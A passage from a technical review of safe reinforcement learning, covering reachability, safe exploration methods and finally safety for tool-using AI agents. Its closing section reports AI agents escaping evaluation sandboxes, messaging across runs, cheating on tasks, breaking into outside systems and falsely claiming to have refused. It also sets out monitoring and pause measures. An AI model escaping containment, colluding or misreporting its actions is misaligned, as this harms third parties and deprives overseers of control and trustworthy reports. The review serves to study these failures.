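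This method needs a model of the environment, and the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has a million points for three variables and a trillion for six. Designers therefore often use neural networks to approximate V, or limit how far ahead they look. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) starts with a limited horizon and obtains the largest possible safe set as the horizon becomes infinite. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a finite horizon long enough to approximate that set. This is reasonable because, as in the braking example, a car either hits something soon or stops.

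*Safe Score Matching* (2026) also covers states from which the agent can't stay safe. The agent pursues reward where it can avoid a violation, and elsewhere minimises the worst future violation. If the measure of violation included impact speed, a car that couldn't avoid a crash would try to hit at the lowest speed it could. SMBPO gives the agent no such incentive, since its penalty is the same for every catastrophe.

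Sometimes an agent must finish a task as well as stay safe. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) faults critics that estimate only the probability of failure, because they can't distinguish a state from which the agent can finish its task from one where it merely never fails. For example, such a critic would give a perfect rating to a car that never leaves its garage. Reach-avoid methods instead look for states from which the agent can reach its goal without failing on the way.

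*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) extends reachability to harms that are acceptable in limited amounts. The agent tracks a budget for future discounted cost and takes an action only if some policy can stay within the remaining budget afterwards. For example, if the budget is 10 and a step incurs a cost of 1, the next budget is 9 / 0.99 ≈ 9.1 when γ is 0.99. The paper uses a different update in random environments, where tracking the exact remainder isn't enough. The agent learns from existing records, and one test used historical ship traffic in the Singapore Strait.

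### How discounting brings the delay back

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually discount the future, which helps their estimates converge. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* that an earlier discounted version of reachability doesn't exactly reproduce the original set of states. Their method multiplies each future margin by a positive factor that shrinks with time. This never changes a margin's sign, so the classification stays correct, and they prove that repeated updates converge to the right values.

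The values still shrink toward zero as the delay grows. With γ = 0.99 and 500 icy positions, the value at the far end of the ice is −0.5 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about −0.003, while safe positions have a value of 0 over an infinite horizon. A network with errors of 0.01 can't reliably distinguish the two.

Tan and colleagues calculate how accurate such a network has to be. Their agent earns 1 per step until it fails, so with γ = 0.99 a safe state is worth 100. A state from which the agent fails after H steps is worth (1 − γ^H) / (1 − γ), or about 10 for H = 10 and 99.3 for H = 500. A threshold between the two values can separate safe states from irrecoverable ones if every estimate is accurate to within half the gap. The largest allowable error is therefore about 45 for H = 10, 18 for H = 100 and only 0.33 for H = 500.

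They didn't have to specify H, but their choice of threshold implied one. At a threshold of 50, perfectly accurate values identify an irrecoverable state only if failure follows within 68 steps. Real estimates are less accurate, even when the agent performs well. A plain DQN in Cart-Pole kept the pole up for an average of 493 steps out of 500, but its values met the conditions for a valid safety test in only 48% of states. Limiting the network's output to the possible range and training it directly on known catastrophe states both raised this percentage.

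Safety critics have the same difficulty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* shows that if every dead-end leads to failure within H steps, the discounted failure probability of a dead-end is at least γ_safe^(H−1), where γ_safe is the critic's own discount factor. For a safe state, this probability is zero under the safest policy, so any threshold between zero and γ_safe^(H−1) separates safe states from dead-ends. With γ_safe = 0.6 and H = 10, the threshold has to be below about 0.01.

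For the model-free baselines on the hopper, however, Thomas and colleagues settled on γ_safe = 0.6 and a threshold of 0.3. At these settings, a fall that is certain to happen in four steps has a value of at most 0.22, which is too low to be flagged. SMBPO simulated ten steps ahead, so some of its advantage may come from detecting falls earlier rather than from the formula for C.

### Catastrophes that act slowly

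The methods treat the failure delay differently, but a long delay causes trouble for all of them.

| Method | What it assumes about the delay | Effect of a long delay |
|---|---|---|
| SMBPO | The designer chooses H and hopes it exceeds H\* | C grows exponentially, and model errors accumulate |
| Single penalty for failure | Some finite limit exists | The penalty grows exponentially |
| Threshold on discounted values | The threshold implies a limit | Safe and irrecoverable states look almost the same |
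| Cap on action probabilities | Failure takes finitely many steps | The values don't change, but the data must connect an action to a distant outcome |
| Reachability | None, or a chosen horizon | A short horizon misses the danger, and a discounted network may too |

Model errors can grow quickly because each imagined step starts from the last prediction. If an error grows by 5% per step, it is 1.6 times as large after ten steps and about 40 billion times as large after 500. The medical study is limited instead by its records, which cover at most 72 hours per patient, so the networks can't link a death to a decision made before the record began.

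Designers can adapt a method to long delays by raising γ or using longer time steps, but both have drawbacks. At ten steps per second, a harm that takes a day to appear has a delay of 864,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, the smallest C would have more than 3,700 digits. Setting γ to 1 − 1/864,000 reduces it to about 1.7, but the agent must then learn how its actions affect rewards a day later. With one step per hour, the delay is only 24 steps, but the agent would act too rarely for tasks such as braking for a pedestrian.

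None of these methods measures H\* from experience. A detector records when a catastrophe happens, but not when it became unavoidable. The observed delay also depends on the agent's behaviour, whereas H\* is the longest delay that any behaviour could achieve. If every recorded failure came within 20 steps, the agent may have done nothing to postpone it, or the slower failures may not have happened yet. The designer therefore has to derive the limit from the physics of the system, as with the stopping time of a car.

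A long failure delay also makes the distance assumption less likely to hold, because the radius that gives a useful warning, up to H\* + 2, grows with the delay. For the car, the radius is 27 steps, or 2.7 seconds. For the harm that takes a day, the zone would contain every state from which the agent could cause the harm within a day, and an optimal policy may have to enter that zone to complete the task.

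## Exploring safely when the assumption cannot be defended

A designer may be unable to defend the distance assumption because reward rises towards the edge or because nobody knows what an optimal policy would do. If she also can't derive a failure delay from the physics of the system, she still needs some other kind of prior knowledge to protect the agent.

### Why some assumption is needed

Suppose an agent has two actions. One brings an unlimited gain and the other an unlimited loss, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. *Learning When Not to Learn* takes this example, the "Heaven or Hell" problem, from earlier work by Plaut and colleagues. The agent can only guess. A better exploration rule doesn't help, because the first informative trial may be the catastrophe.

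Theorists measure performance in such problems by *regret*, the reward that the best policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. In the Heaven or Hell problem, no algorithm can guarantee low regret. The methods below avoid this by starting the agent with a belief about how the environment works, a known limit on how abruptly danger can increase, a policy that is already safe, permission to do nothing, or someone to ask.

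### Exploring only where there is a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel's way-back criterion also gives a method of exploration. The agent doesn't know its environment, so it uses a *belief*, a probability distribution over the environments it might be in, to calculate its chance of getting home. It then explores with the usual bonus for visiting unfamiliar places, but chooses only among δ-safe policies, which keep this chance at δ or above.

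The agent needs a single return policy that works with high enough probability across all the environments it considers possible. Even if every environment contains a way back, a wrong turn may strand the agent if the way back leads up in half of them and left in the other half, and it can't tell which half it is in.

Averaging the possible environments into one is also misleading. Suppose a rover can step down onto a ledge, and the only way back is a climb that is possible in 80% of the environments it considers. In the average environment, each attempt at the climb succeeds with probability 0.8, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to get back. But in any one environment the climb works either every time or never, so the chance of getting back is 0.8 however often the rover tries.

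Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. They therefore use a lower bound that is easier to compute. It keeps the average environment but subtracts a correction for every uncertain move. If a move works either always or never, and works with probability p, the correction is 2p(1 − p). For the climb this is 0.32, and the estimated chance v of getting back satisfies

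v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32,

so v = 0.6. The estimate is too low, but this is the safe direction in which to be wrong. It puts the risk of getting stuck at 0.4 when the true risk is 0.2. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same doubling in one of their grid worlds.

They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a real part of Mars, a 2 km by 1 km area divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only those of up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. It had rough height data from orbit and could measure nearby heights more accurately. The table shows how much the rover reduced the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of its height map in 15,000 steps.

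| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the constraint to the average environment did equally badly, even at a level of 0.98. At a level of 1.0, safe exploration was impossible because no route was certain to allow a return. Among the three levels tested, the rover learned more when it accepted more risk, but these figures measure how much it learned, not how often it became unable to return.

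The safety level also covers only a single plan, not the whole mission, because the algorithm replans after every step and treats the rover's current position as its new home. A level of 0.98 allows each plan a 2% risk of losing the way back. If 100 successive plans each used all of that risk and the risks were independent, the rover would have only about a 13% chance of keeping a way back throughout.

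The method needs a belief that assigns realistic probabilities to the dangers that exist. If the rover's belief leaves out loose sand, the rover will overestimate its chance of getting back from a sandy slope.

### Extending a safe set step by step

If danger increases gradually from place to place, a measurement in one state also gives information about neighbouring states. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause applied this idea to environments with finitely many states in 2016, building on methods for safely tuning a system's settings. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) present a faster version in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*.

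Let g(s) be the safety of state s, and let h be the threshold below which a state is unsafe. The designer knows h but not g. She also knows a few safe states to start from and a constant L, such that g never changes by more than L per unit of distance. From its measurements, the agent calculates a lower bound l(s′) on the safety of a state s′ it has already certified. It can then certify another state s if

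l(s′) − L · (distance from s′ to s) ≥ h.

The agent must also be able to reach s and return from it without leaving the certified states. This is a returnability requirement, although here the agent knows in advance where every move leads.

One of the tests by Murali and colleagues uses Martian terrain. The safety of a cell is minus the tangent of its slope, and slopes above 29 degrees are unsafe, so h is −0.554. They set L to 0.08. With their settings, one step of the expansion could go as follows:

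1. The rover has ten measurements from a cell and its immediate neighbours, with an average of −0.268. This corresponds to a slope of 15 degrees.
2. The formula for the margin of error gives 0.146, of which 0.08 allows for differences between neighbouring cells and 0.066 for sensor noise. The lower bound is therefore −0.268 − 0.146 = −0.414.
3. For a cell one unit away, the bound is −0.414 − 0.08 = −0.494. This is above −0.554, so the rover can certify the cell if it also has a safe way there and back.
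4. For a cell two units away, the bound is −0.414 − 0.16 = −0.574, which is too low. The rover has to collect more data first.

With 100 measurements the margin shrinks to 0.101, and the cell two units away passes with a bound of −0.529. With a single measurement the margin is 0.350, which is too large for the rover to certify even the cell it measured if it didn't already know it was safe.

More data never removes the 0.08 allowance for differences between cells. Even with a perfect estimate of a cell's slope, the rover can use that cell to certify a neighbour only if the slope is below about 21.5 degrees. The rover therefore keeps a margin from dangerous terrain, much as it would with a danger zone. The width of this margin depends on L and the quality of the data, and the designer doesn't have to claim anything about where an optimal policy would go.

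Murali and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the agent never enters an unsafe state during the run. After exploring, it also earns a return within 2β/(1 − γ) of the best safe policy's return, where β is the margin of error at which exploration stops. This second guarantee is weak at the settings above. Because β must exceed 0.08, the guarantee allows a shortfall of more than 16 when γ is 0.99, out of a maximum possible return of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

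Earlier methods estimated g with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a value and its uncertainty at every point. Its computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali and colleagues instead take a weighted average of nearby measurements, which they can update in constant time. On the Martian terrain, their agent finished exploring in 0.79 seconds without entering an unsafe state, while an agent using a Gaussian process took 10.73 seconds and entered one.

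They also report that their agent certified 1,979 states as safe and the other agent 674. But the terrain was a grid of 1,600 cells (40 by 40), and a sixth of them were unsafe, so 1,979 can't be the number of different safe cells. It is therefore unclear how much more terrain the new method certified as safe.

The guarantee depends on a correct L. If safety could change by 0.2 per cell, the neighbour certified in step 3 could have a value of −0.614, which corresponds to a slope of more than 31 degrees, and the rover would drive onto it without warning. At the edge of a cliff, safety changes so abruptly that a correct L would be very large, and the agent could certify almost nothing beyond its starting states.

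### When moves don't go as planned

A rover on sand may skid into a cell it didn't choose. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, extend the smoothness approach to such random moves. Their agent knows how likely each outcome of a move is, but not which states are unsafe. It enters a new state only if it can certify as safe every state where the move might end, and can return from each of them to its earlier safe set however it skids on the way.

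The method was tested on a simulated ground robot that moved to the intended cell only 35% of the time and otherwise skidded into one of two diagonal neighbouring cells. In 80 trials on eight maps, the robot always reached its goal and never entered an unsafe state. An earlier method that ignores skidding reached the goal in 35% of trials and entered an unsafe state in the other 65%.

The results were weaker in continuous spaces, where the agent can't list every possible outcome. Shinde and colleagues therefore gave up the guarantee of a way back and treated the random part of each move as Gaussian noise. The robot entered an unsafe state in 6.8% of 425 runs, compared with 49.8% for the earlier method. They attribute the remaining failures mainly to poor settings of the Gaussian process. These settings determine how far the agent generalises from each measurement, so choosing them poorly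 is the practical counterpart of choosing L too small.

A robot that finds no state it can certify as safe has to stop or accept more risk. In one variant, the robot narrowed its margin of error by 1% whenever it was stuck, down to a fixed minimum. This robot reached the goal in 88% of runs instead of 70%, but entered an unsafe state in 9.9% instead of 6.8%.

The same method let a simulated robot arm push past containers that looked identical but differed in weight and balance. Tipping one too far counted as unsafe. The arm tipped a container too far in two of 55 trials when it assumed a small amount of randomness in its movements, and in none when it assumed slightly more, although it then reached its goal less often. The version that ignored randomness did so in about half the trials.

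### Starting from a safe policy

For many machines, the designer has no map of safe states but does have a dull policy that works, such as one that holds a pole upright. In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2022) start from such a policy and gradually improve it. Their agent doesn't know how its environment works, so it learns a model that predicts a set of possible next states. The designer labels the unsafe states in advance.

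To check a policy, the program trains a *barrier certificate*, a function h that gives every state a number and satisfies three conditions:

1. h is at least 0 in the starting state.
2. h is below 0 in every unsafe state.
3. If h is at least 0 in some state, it is also at least 0 in every next state that the model considers possible under the policy.

The first condition ensures that the agent starts in the region where h is at least 0, the second that this region contains no unsafe states, and the third that the agent never leaves it. The region contains no irrecoverable states either, because following the policy from inside it never leads to failure. The agent therefore needs neither a failure delay nor a radius.

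The program builds the first two conditions into the form of h. It then searches for states that violate the third and adjusts h until it finds no more. The agent then explores inside the region. It considers several slightly random actions and takes one whose predicted outcomes all stay inside, or follows the certified policy if there is none. The new data make the model more precise, which lets the program certify a larger region and a better policy.

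Luo and Ma deliberately chose tasks in which good behaviour lies close to failure. One task, Tilt, rewards the agent for holding a pole at about 24 degrees, the largest angle at which its motor can keep the pole balanced. A slight overshoot can make a fall unavoidable, although the designer labels only angles beyond 86 degrees as unsafe. An optimal policy spends nearly all its time at the edge of the irrecoverable states, so the distance assumption is false for any radius large enough to give a useful warning.

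Their algorithm had no violations in Tilt or the three other tasks, over four runs of each. The other methods had many, with at least 80 unsafe runs even in the simple pendulum tasks. Their algorithm did give up some reward, and in two of the tasks an ordinary algorithm with no protection ended with the highest return.

Zero violations in these tests does not guarantee safety. Condition 3 protects the agent only if the model's predictions include the true next state. Luo and Ma approximate the set of possible next states with the predictions of several neural networks, which could all be wrong in the same way. The search for violations can also miss one. Luo and Ma state that they don't aim for an end-to-end formal guarantee. The tasks have only two to four state variables, and Luo and Ma found it harder to learn an accurate model when there were more variables.

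### Spending a safety budget

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, also start from a safe policy, but they assign a cost to each unsafe event and require the expected discounted cost of an episode to stay within a budget d. The starting policy comes from a simulator or recorded data, and must stay within the budget in every environment that the initial knowledge allows.

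Before each action, the agent adds the cost incurred so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the action and then follows the safe policy. If the total is below the budget d, it takes the action. Otherwise it switches to the safe policy. For example, suppose d is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 4. If the estimate is 4.5, the total is 8.5 and the agent takes the action. If the estimate is 6.5, the total is 10.5 and it switches to the safe policy.

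The estimate is pessimistic because it includes a penalty for every step on which the agent's model is uncertain. As the model improves, the penalty shrinks and the agent can do more by itself. The agent practises in the model, where an episode ends as soon as the safe policy would take over. It then receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the safe policy would have earned from there. This encourages the agent to find behaviour that outperforms the safe policy and keeps the pessimistic estimate low enough to avoid triggering it.

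Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every training episode stays within the budget. They also bound the total regret over N episodes on the order of Γ^(7/2)·√N, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the environment. If Γ grows slowly enough with N, the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

They tested the method on a small remote-controlled racing car that had to reach a point behind three tyres. The safe policy came from a simulator. Over five training runs on the real car, the agent earned roughly twice as much reward as that policy and stayed within the budget throughout.

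This guarantee concerns an average, so it doesn't rule out a catastrophe. If a crash costs 1,000 and the budget is 10, a policy that crashes in one episode out of 100 is within the budget (ignoring discounting). Wendl and colleagues say that limiting the risk of entering particular states is an open problem, as is learning in a single long run without resets.

Their regret bound also assumes that the optimal policy's expected cost is strictly below the budget. This loosely resembles the distance assumption, since both require an optimal policy to keep away from a limit, but the gap here is in expected cost and can be arbitrarily small.

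Other methods use a safe policy whose average harm is below the limit by a known amount. *Learning When Not to Learn* points out that they also assume a bound on how much harm a single step can do. Suppose the limit is an average harm of 10 per step, the safe policy causes 3, and the worst possible action causes 100. An agent can then take an unknown action with a probability of about 7%, since 0.93 × 3 + 0.07 × 100 is just below 10. If the harm has no upper bound, the permitted probability is zero.

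### Doing nothing when the situation is unfamiliar

*Learning When Not to Learn* studies harm without an upper bound. In each round, an agent sees an input x, a list of numbers that describes the situation, and either *commits*, which means following a policy it already has, or *abstains*. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, while abstaining always earns 0. The input 0 represents a familiar situation, so the size of x measures how unfamiliar the current one is. The agent knows that committing earns a positive reward at 0 and that this reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

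The paper proves two limits on what an agent can achieve:

- **An agent must look before it commits.** Suppose the reward for committing is 1 − L‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the distance of x from 0, and very unfamiliar inputs are common enough for the average distance to be infinite. An agent that always commits in the first round then has infinite expected regret. This covers standard algorithms that begin by trying every action once.
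- **Caution doesn't help if nothing is familiar.** If there are T rounds and every input is at a distance of T, no algorithm can make its average regret per round shrink towards zero as T grows.

The second result follows from a coin toss between two environments. Committing always earns 1 in the good environment, but earns 1 − LT in the bad one. The agent can only find out which environment it is in by committing. If it never commits, it misses out on 1 per round in the good environment, so its expected regret is T/2. If it commits even once, it has a 50% chance of losing LT − 1, so its expected regret is at least (LT − 1)/2. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, these are 500 and 499.5. Any mixture of the two strategies therefore has an expected regret of at least 499.5, about half the maximum reward per round.

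For inputs from a fixed distribution, the paper gives an algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero. It sets a trusted region around the familiar input, with a radius that depends on the number of rounds. The agent abstains outside this region, and inside it commits unless its evidence already shows that committing is harmful. This limits the size of mistakes but does not prevent them. With L = 1 and a radius of 10, one round inside the region can lose at most 10. The regret bound grows exponentially with the number of values in x, so it is most useful when x has few values.

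This agent stays close to familiar situations, whereas an agent with a fear model avoids situations that have harmed it before. A fear model may give a low output for a danger that looks new, so an agent that relies on one will not necessarily be cautious in an unfamiliar situation.

The approach fails if inaction is harmful. A delivery robot can usually stop and wait, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash, and a surgical robot can't abandon an operation halfway through.

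### Asking a mentor

An agent that can't safely do nothing may be able to ask a mentor. In the theoretical work on mentors, the agent decides for itself when to ask, before it acts, unlike in human blocking and PAINT. *Learning When Not to Learn* lists several researchers, including Plaut and colleagues (in two 2025 papers) and Kosoy (in 2019), who have proved regret bounds for such agents when some mistakes are irreversible and the number of questions is limited.

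A mentor solves the Heaven or Hell problem by supplying the missing information. But a mentor who understands the danger has to be available whenever the agent asks, which becomes expensive when many agents are in use. If the mentor confidently recommends the wrong action, the agent has no protection.

### Starting in danger

Kosoy's approach is called *delegative reinforcement learning*. At any step, the agent can let an advisor act in its place, and it learns from what the advisor does. In the simplest version, the advisor must never take an action that sacrifices long-term value. The agent can then safely copy any action it has seen the advisor take in the same situation.

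This requirement is too strict if a catastrophe is already on its way. Suppose a reactor is overheating and may explode at any moment. Every minute of delay loses some expected value, so only an advisor who immediately does the best possible thing meets the requirement, and such an advisor wouldn't need the agent.

A later version therefore separates *dangerous* states, in which a catastrophe is impending, from *safe* ones, in which someone has averted it. In safe states, the advisor must still avoid any long-term loss. In dangerous states, the theory allows a small probability p of disaster at each step. The advisor must also choose the best action in each situation with at least some fixed probability.

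The agent starts with a finite list of possible environments that includes the true one. From time to time it picks an environment from the list, with probabilities that reflect the evidence so far, and follows the best plan for that environment. If the plan requires an action that might be ruinous, the agent lets the advisor decide. It drops environments that have become too improbable or whose plans require actions it now considers unsafe.

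Let τ be the average number of steps that the optimal policy needs to end the danger. In the cases of most interest, the agent's regret, measured as an average per step, is at most of the order of

p · τ^(1/4) / (1 − γ)^(3/4).

The bound is small if disasters are rare enough and the optimal policy can end the danger quickly.

Suppose, for example, that stopping the catastrophe requires entering a secret code of n binary digits, and that confirming a wrong code triggers it. The advisor types digits at random but can tell whether a complete code is right. With n = 30 and a catastrophe risk of p = 1/30⁵ per step, or about one in 24 million, the advisor alone would need on the order of a billion steps to type the right code, and the catastrophe would almost certainly come first. If the agent knows that the code is one of ten candidates, the two can succeed together, because the agent can type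 each candidate and let the advisor judge it. Typing and deleting all ten takes about 600 steps, with a total risk of about one in 40,000, plus the risk while the advisor decides.

The general bound is much weaker than the result of this calculation. If p falls as 1/n⁵ and 1 − γ as 1/n⁶, the bound shrinks only as 1/n^(1/4). Leaving constants aside, it is 0.43 for n = 30 and reaches 0.1 only at n = 10,000. The theorem shows that an agent can in principle avert a catastrophe that its advisor can't, but we can learn little from it about any particular system.

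A designer who relies on the distance assumption discourages the agent from entering the danger zone. In delegative learning, the agent starts inside that zone and has to act to get out, because staying put or abstaining lets the catastrophe happen. The only actions that could save it are unfamiliar, so an agent that avoided unfamiliar actions could not escape.

The distance assumption concerns how rarely an optimal policy is in danger, whereas the bound above concerns how long it takes to end the danger. An optimal policy that leaves the danger zone after 30 steps and never returns has a long-run visit rate of 0, so Definition 2.1 can hold even though those 30 steps determine whether the agent avoids catastrophe. A penalty on danger states would reward a quick exit but wouldn't show the agent how to find one.

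### Comparing the premises

The methods differ in what the designer must know, how well they protect the agent from a first catastrophe, and what goes wrong if their premises are false.

| Approach | What the designer must know | Protection against a first catastrophe | If the premise is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returnability | A realistic belief about possible environments | A chosen probability of return for each plan, and none against harms that leave a way back | The agent overestimates its chance of return and gets stuck |
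| Smoothness | Safe starting states, the effects of each move, and L | High probability of never entering an unsafe state | The agent certifies an unsafe state and enters it |
| Barrier certificate | A safe policy and the labels of unsafe states | No violations in four small tasks, but no formal guarantee | The agent leaves the certified region without noticing |
| Safe policy with a budget | A safe policy and reliable limits on the model's error | A limit on expected cost, which can permit rare catastrophes | The agent exceeds the budget |
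| Abstention | A harmless way to do nothing, a familiar situation, and L | A limit on the size of each loss | Inaction causes harm, or a loss is larger than expected |
| Delegative learning | A list containing the true environment, and a competent advisor | High probability if the danger is short and disasters are rare | The agent follows a plan for the wrong environment, or the advisor makes a fatal mistake |

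If the distance assumption is false, a fear penalty mainly reduces reward, whereas a method in the table can lead to the catastrophe it was supposed to prevent if its premise is false. The methods in the table give stronger protection during learning, but the designer relies on their premises from the first step.

Several of these premises are easier to check than the distance assumption, because they don't refer to optimal behaviour. A designer can survey part of the terrain to estimate L, run the starting policy under supervision, or test whether the machine can stop safely in every situation it is likely to meet. A survey may miss a steep slope, so she should set L above her estimate and accept that the agent will explore less.

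## Judging the assumption for AI agents that use software tools

Some language models now work as agents. A program lets the model run shell commands, open web pages, query databases and send messages, and returns the results. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, so they too explore by trial and error. In the physical tasks discussed so far, a catastrophe usually takes several steps, but a software agent can delete a company's database or send a private file to a stranger with one command.

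### States, steps and distance

The state of a software agent includes every file, database and account it can affect, its current permissions, and whatever outsiders have already seen. It also includes the conversation so far, because that influences what the agent does next.

A step is one call to a tool, but steps vary in how much they do. An agent can delete 1,000 files with 1,000 calls, or write a script that deletes them all in one. The number of calls before a catastrophe is therefore a poor measure of the time or effort needed to cause it.

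If an agent has permission to delete the database, it is always one transition from doing so, even while it reads a web page. Under Definition 2.1 with any radius above 1, the danger zone is then the whole state space, as in a fully connected environment, and ε is 1. To get a useful distance, the designer can measure how likely a catastrophe is, or change the environment so that a single command can no longer cause one.

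### Which actions can someone undo?

The designer first has to decide which states count as catastrophes. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes by how well someone can recover from them. R0 calls only read data. R1 calls must allow the earlier state to be restored exactly, while R2 calls may leave a limited difference that the responsible party accepts. R4, the worst class, includes sending content to outsiders. Exact restoration requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that the agent already has the authority to write it back, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

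They rated 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Of these, 333 were in R0 and 115 were in R4, the worst class, which held more than half of the 203 tools above R0. The ratings are draft judgements, not measurements. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI help, he agreed with only 75 and rated 67 higher.

An action can also become impossible to undo while the agent does nothing. In one test, restoring a saved copy of a file recovered the original text but erased what another writer had since added. The agent's own account is also an unreliable way to detect catastrophes. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that some agents take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused.

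Waghmare and Sufi also applied a gate to recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gate requires a person's approval for any call rated R2 or higher. Once the agent has read data, the gate also rates any call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. In 1,209 harmless runs with 8,761 calls, it would have required approval for 1,904 calls, about 22%. If the designer labelled all these calls catastrophic, the agent could do little ordinary work.

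The gate flagged the harmful action in all 29 attacked runs where the researchers could identify one, while a simpler rule based on reading and writing flagged 18. The gate caught the other 11 only because it treated web visits as a possible way for data to leak. Since the runs were recordings, they can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

### Adding distance by design

A designer can't change how fast a car brakes on a given road, but she can add steps between a software agent and a catastrophe. If the database has a backup that the agent can't access, deleting the database no longer destroys the data. If the agent runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer with no internet connection, it has to escape the sandbox before it can harm an outside system.

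Revocable permissions add useful distance only if a person revokes them in time. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent that makes one call every ten seconds could make 360 calls in that hour. For this response to work, the radius would have to be at least 360 calls, just as a car's radius has to cover its stopping distance. A monitor that blocks calls before they run can work with a much smaller radius, but only if it recognises the dangerous call.

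The designer uses the transitions she knows about to calculate the distance to a catastrophe. An unknown flaw in the software adds a transition, which can shorten the shortest path but never lengthen it, so her figure is an upper limit on the true distance. A capable agent may find such a flaw before she does.

### Where the presumed distances were wrong

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents ran in a sandbox that was supposed to prevent uncontrolled access to the internet, but they got out and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had tested and validated the sandbox, but that the agents found previously unknown flaws.

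There were warnings before the Hugging Face compromise. OpenAI's technical incident report dates the first failed attempt to get out to 8 May and the first success to no later than 26 May. Around then, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led staff to one of the evaluations, but they advised that it did not have to stop. OpenAI made repairs in early July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet again the next day and compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July.

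The distance was also shorter than for an agent working alone, because agents in separate runs found a way to exchange messages, so one could continue where another had stopped. If getting out takes ten steps and earlier agents have completed seven, the next agent is three steps away. Resetting each agent's sandbox doesn't restore the original distance if the agents have changed a service they all share.

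The test also gave agents a reason to look for a way out. It had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever answered 198 of them correctly. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones agents discussed in their messages during the incident. If a task has no known legitimate solution, cheating may be the only way to earn its reward.

However, the incident doesn't show that an optimal policy would have attacked Hugging Face. Most of the agents already had the correct answer by cheating, but kept going because they wrongly believed the grader required more. The extra effort didn't raise their scores. An agent that maximised the actual score might still have left the sandbox to find answers, but it would have had no reason to continue once it had them. The incident is clear evidence that the presumed distance was wrong, but weaker evidence about ε.

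Anthropic wrongly assumed that its models were separated from real systems during evaluations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which the models gained unauthorised access to such systems. The prompt stated that the models had no internet access, but a third party's configuration mistake had given it to them. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence.

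According to Anthropic's reply to earlier questions, cited in a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the first incident went undetected for about three months. In one case, the model recognised that its action would be an attack if the environment were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. A learned aversion to danger may not protect an agent that mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

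These failures continued after the summer's repairs. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a late-September Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

### Testing the boundary

After these incidents, developers have to treat distance from catastrophe as an engineering claim and keep testing it. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation, to let the model try to escape under close human supervision, and to check that each task has a solution. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) rules out live internet access during frontier training and describes teams of its strongest models continuously trying to get past the barriers.

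A test with no crossings is weak evidence unless it includes many independent runs, as with the recordings used to estimate the visit rate. It also covers only the models tested, and a more capable model may find a path they missed.

Longer runs also give an agent more chances to fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI concluded that tests should match the length of real runs.

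Several barriers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three barriers each fail in 1% of runs and the failures are independent, all three fail together in one run in a million. If one flaw causes all three to fail, they can fail together in 1% of runs.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A *safety case* is an evidence-based argument about a system's risks, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those fields. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news summary by 卜, reports that another team member must write a report looking for flaws in the argument, and that training must pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority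 alert in time. Developers must also have a plan to pause all affected runs if a new flaw undermines the case. A claimed distance from catastrophe would need the same kind of review and pause plan, because one new flaw can invalidate it.

### Predicting a catastrophe from the current state

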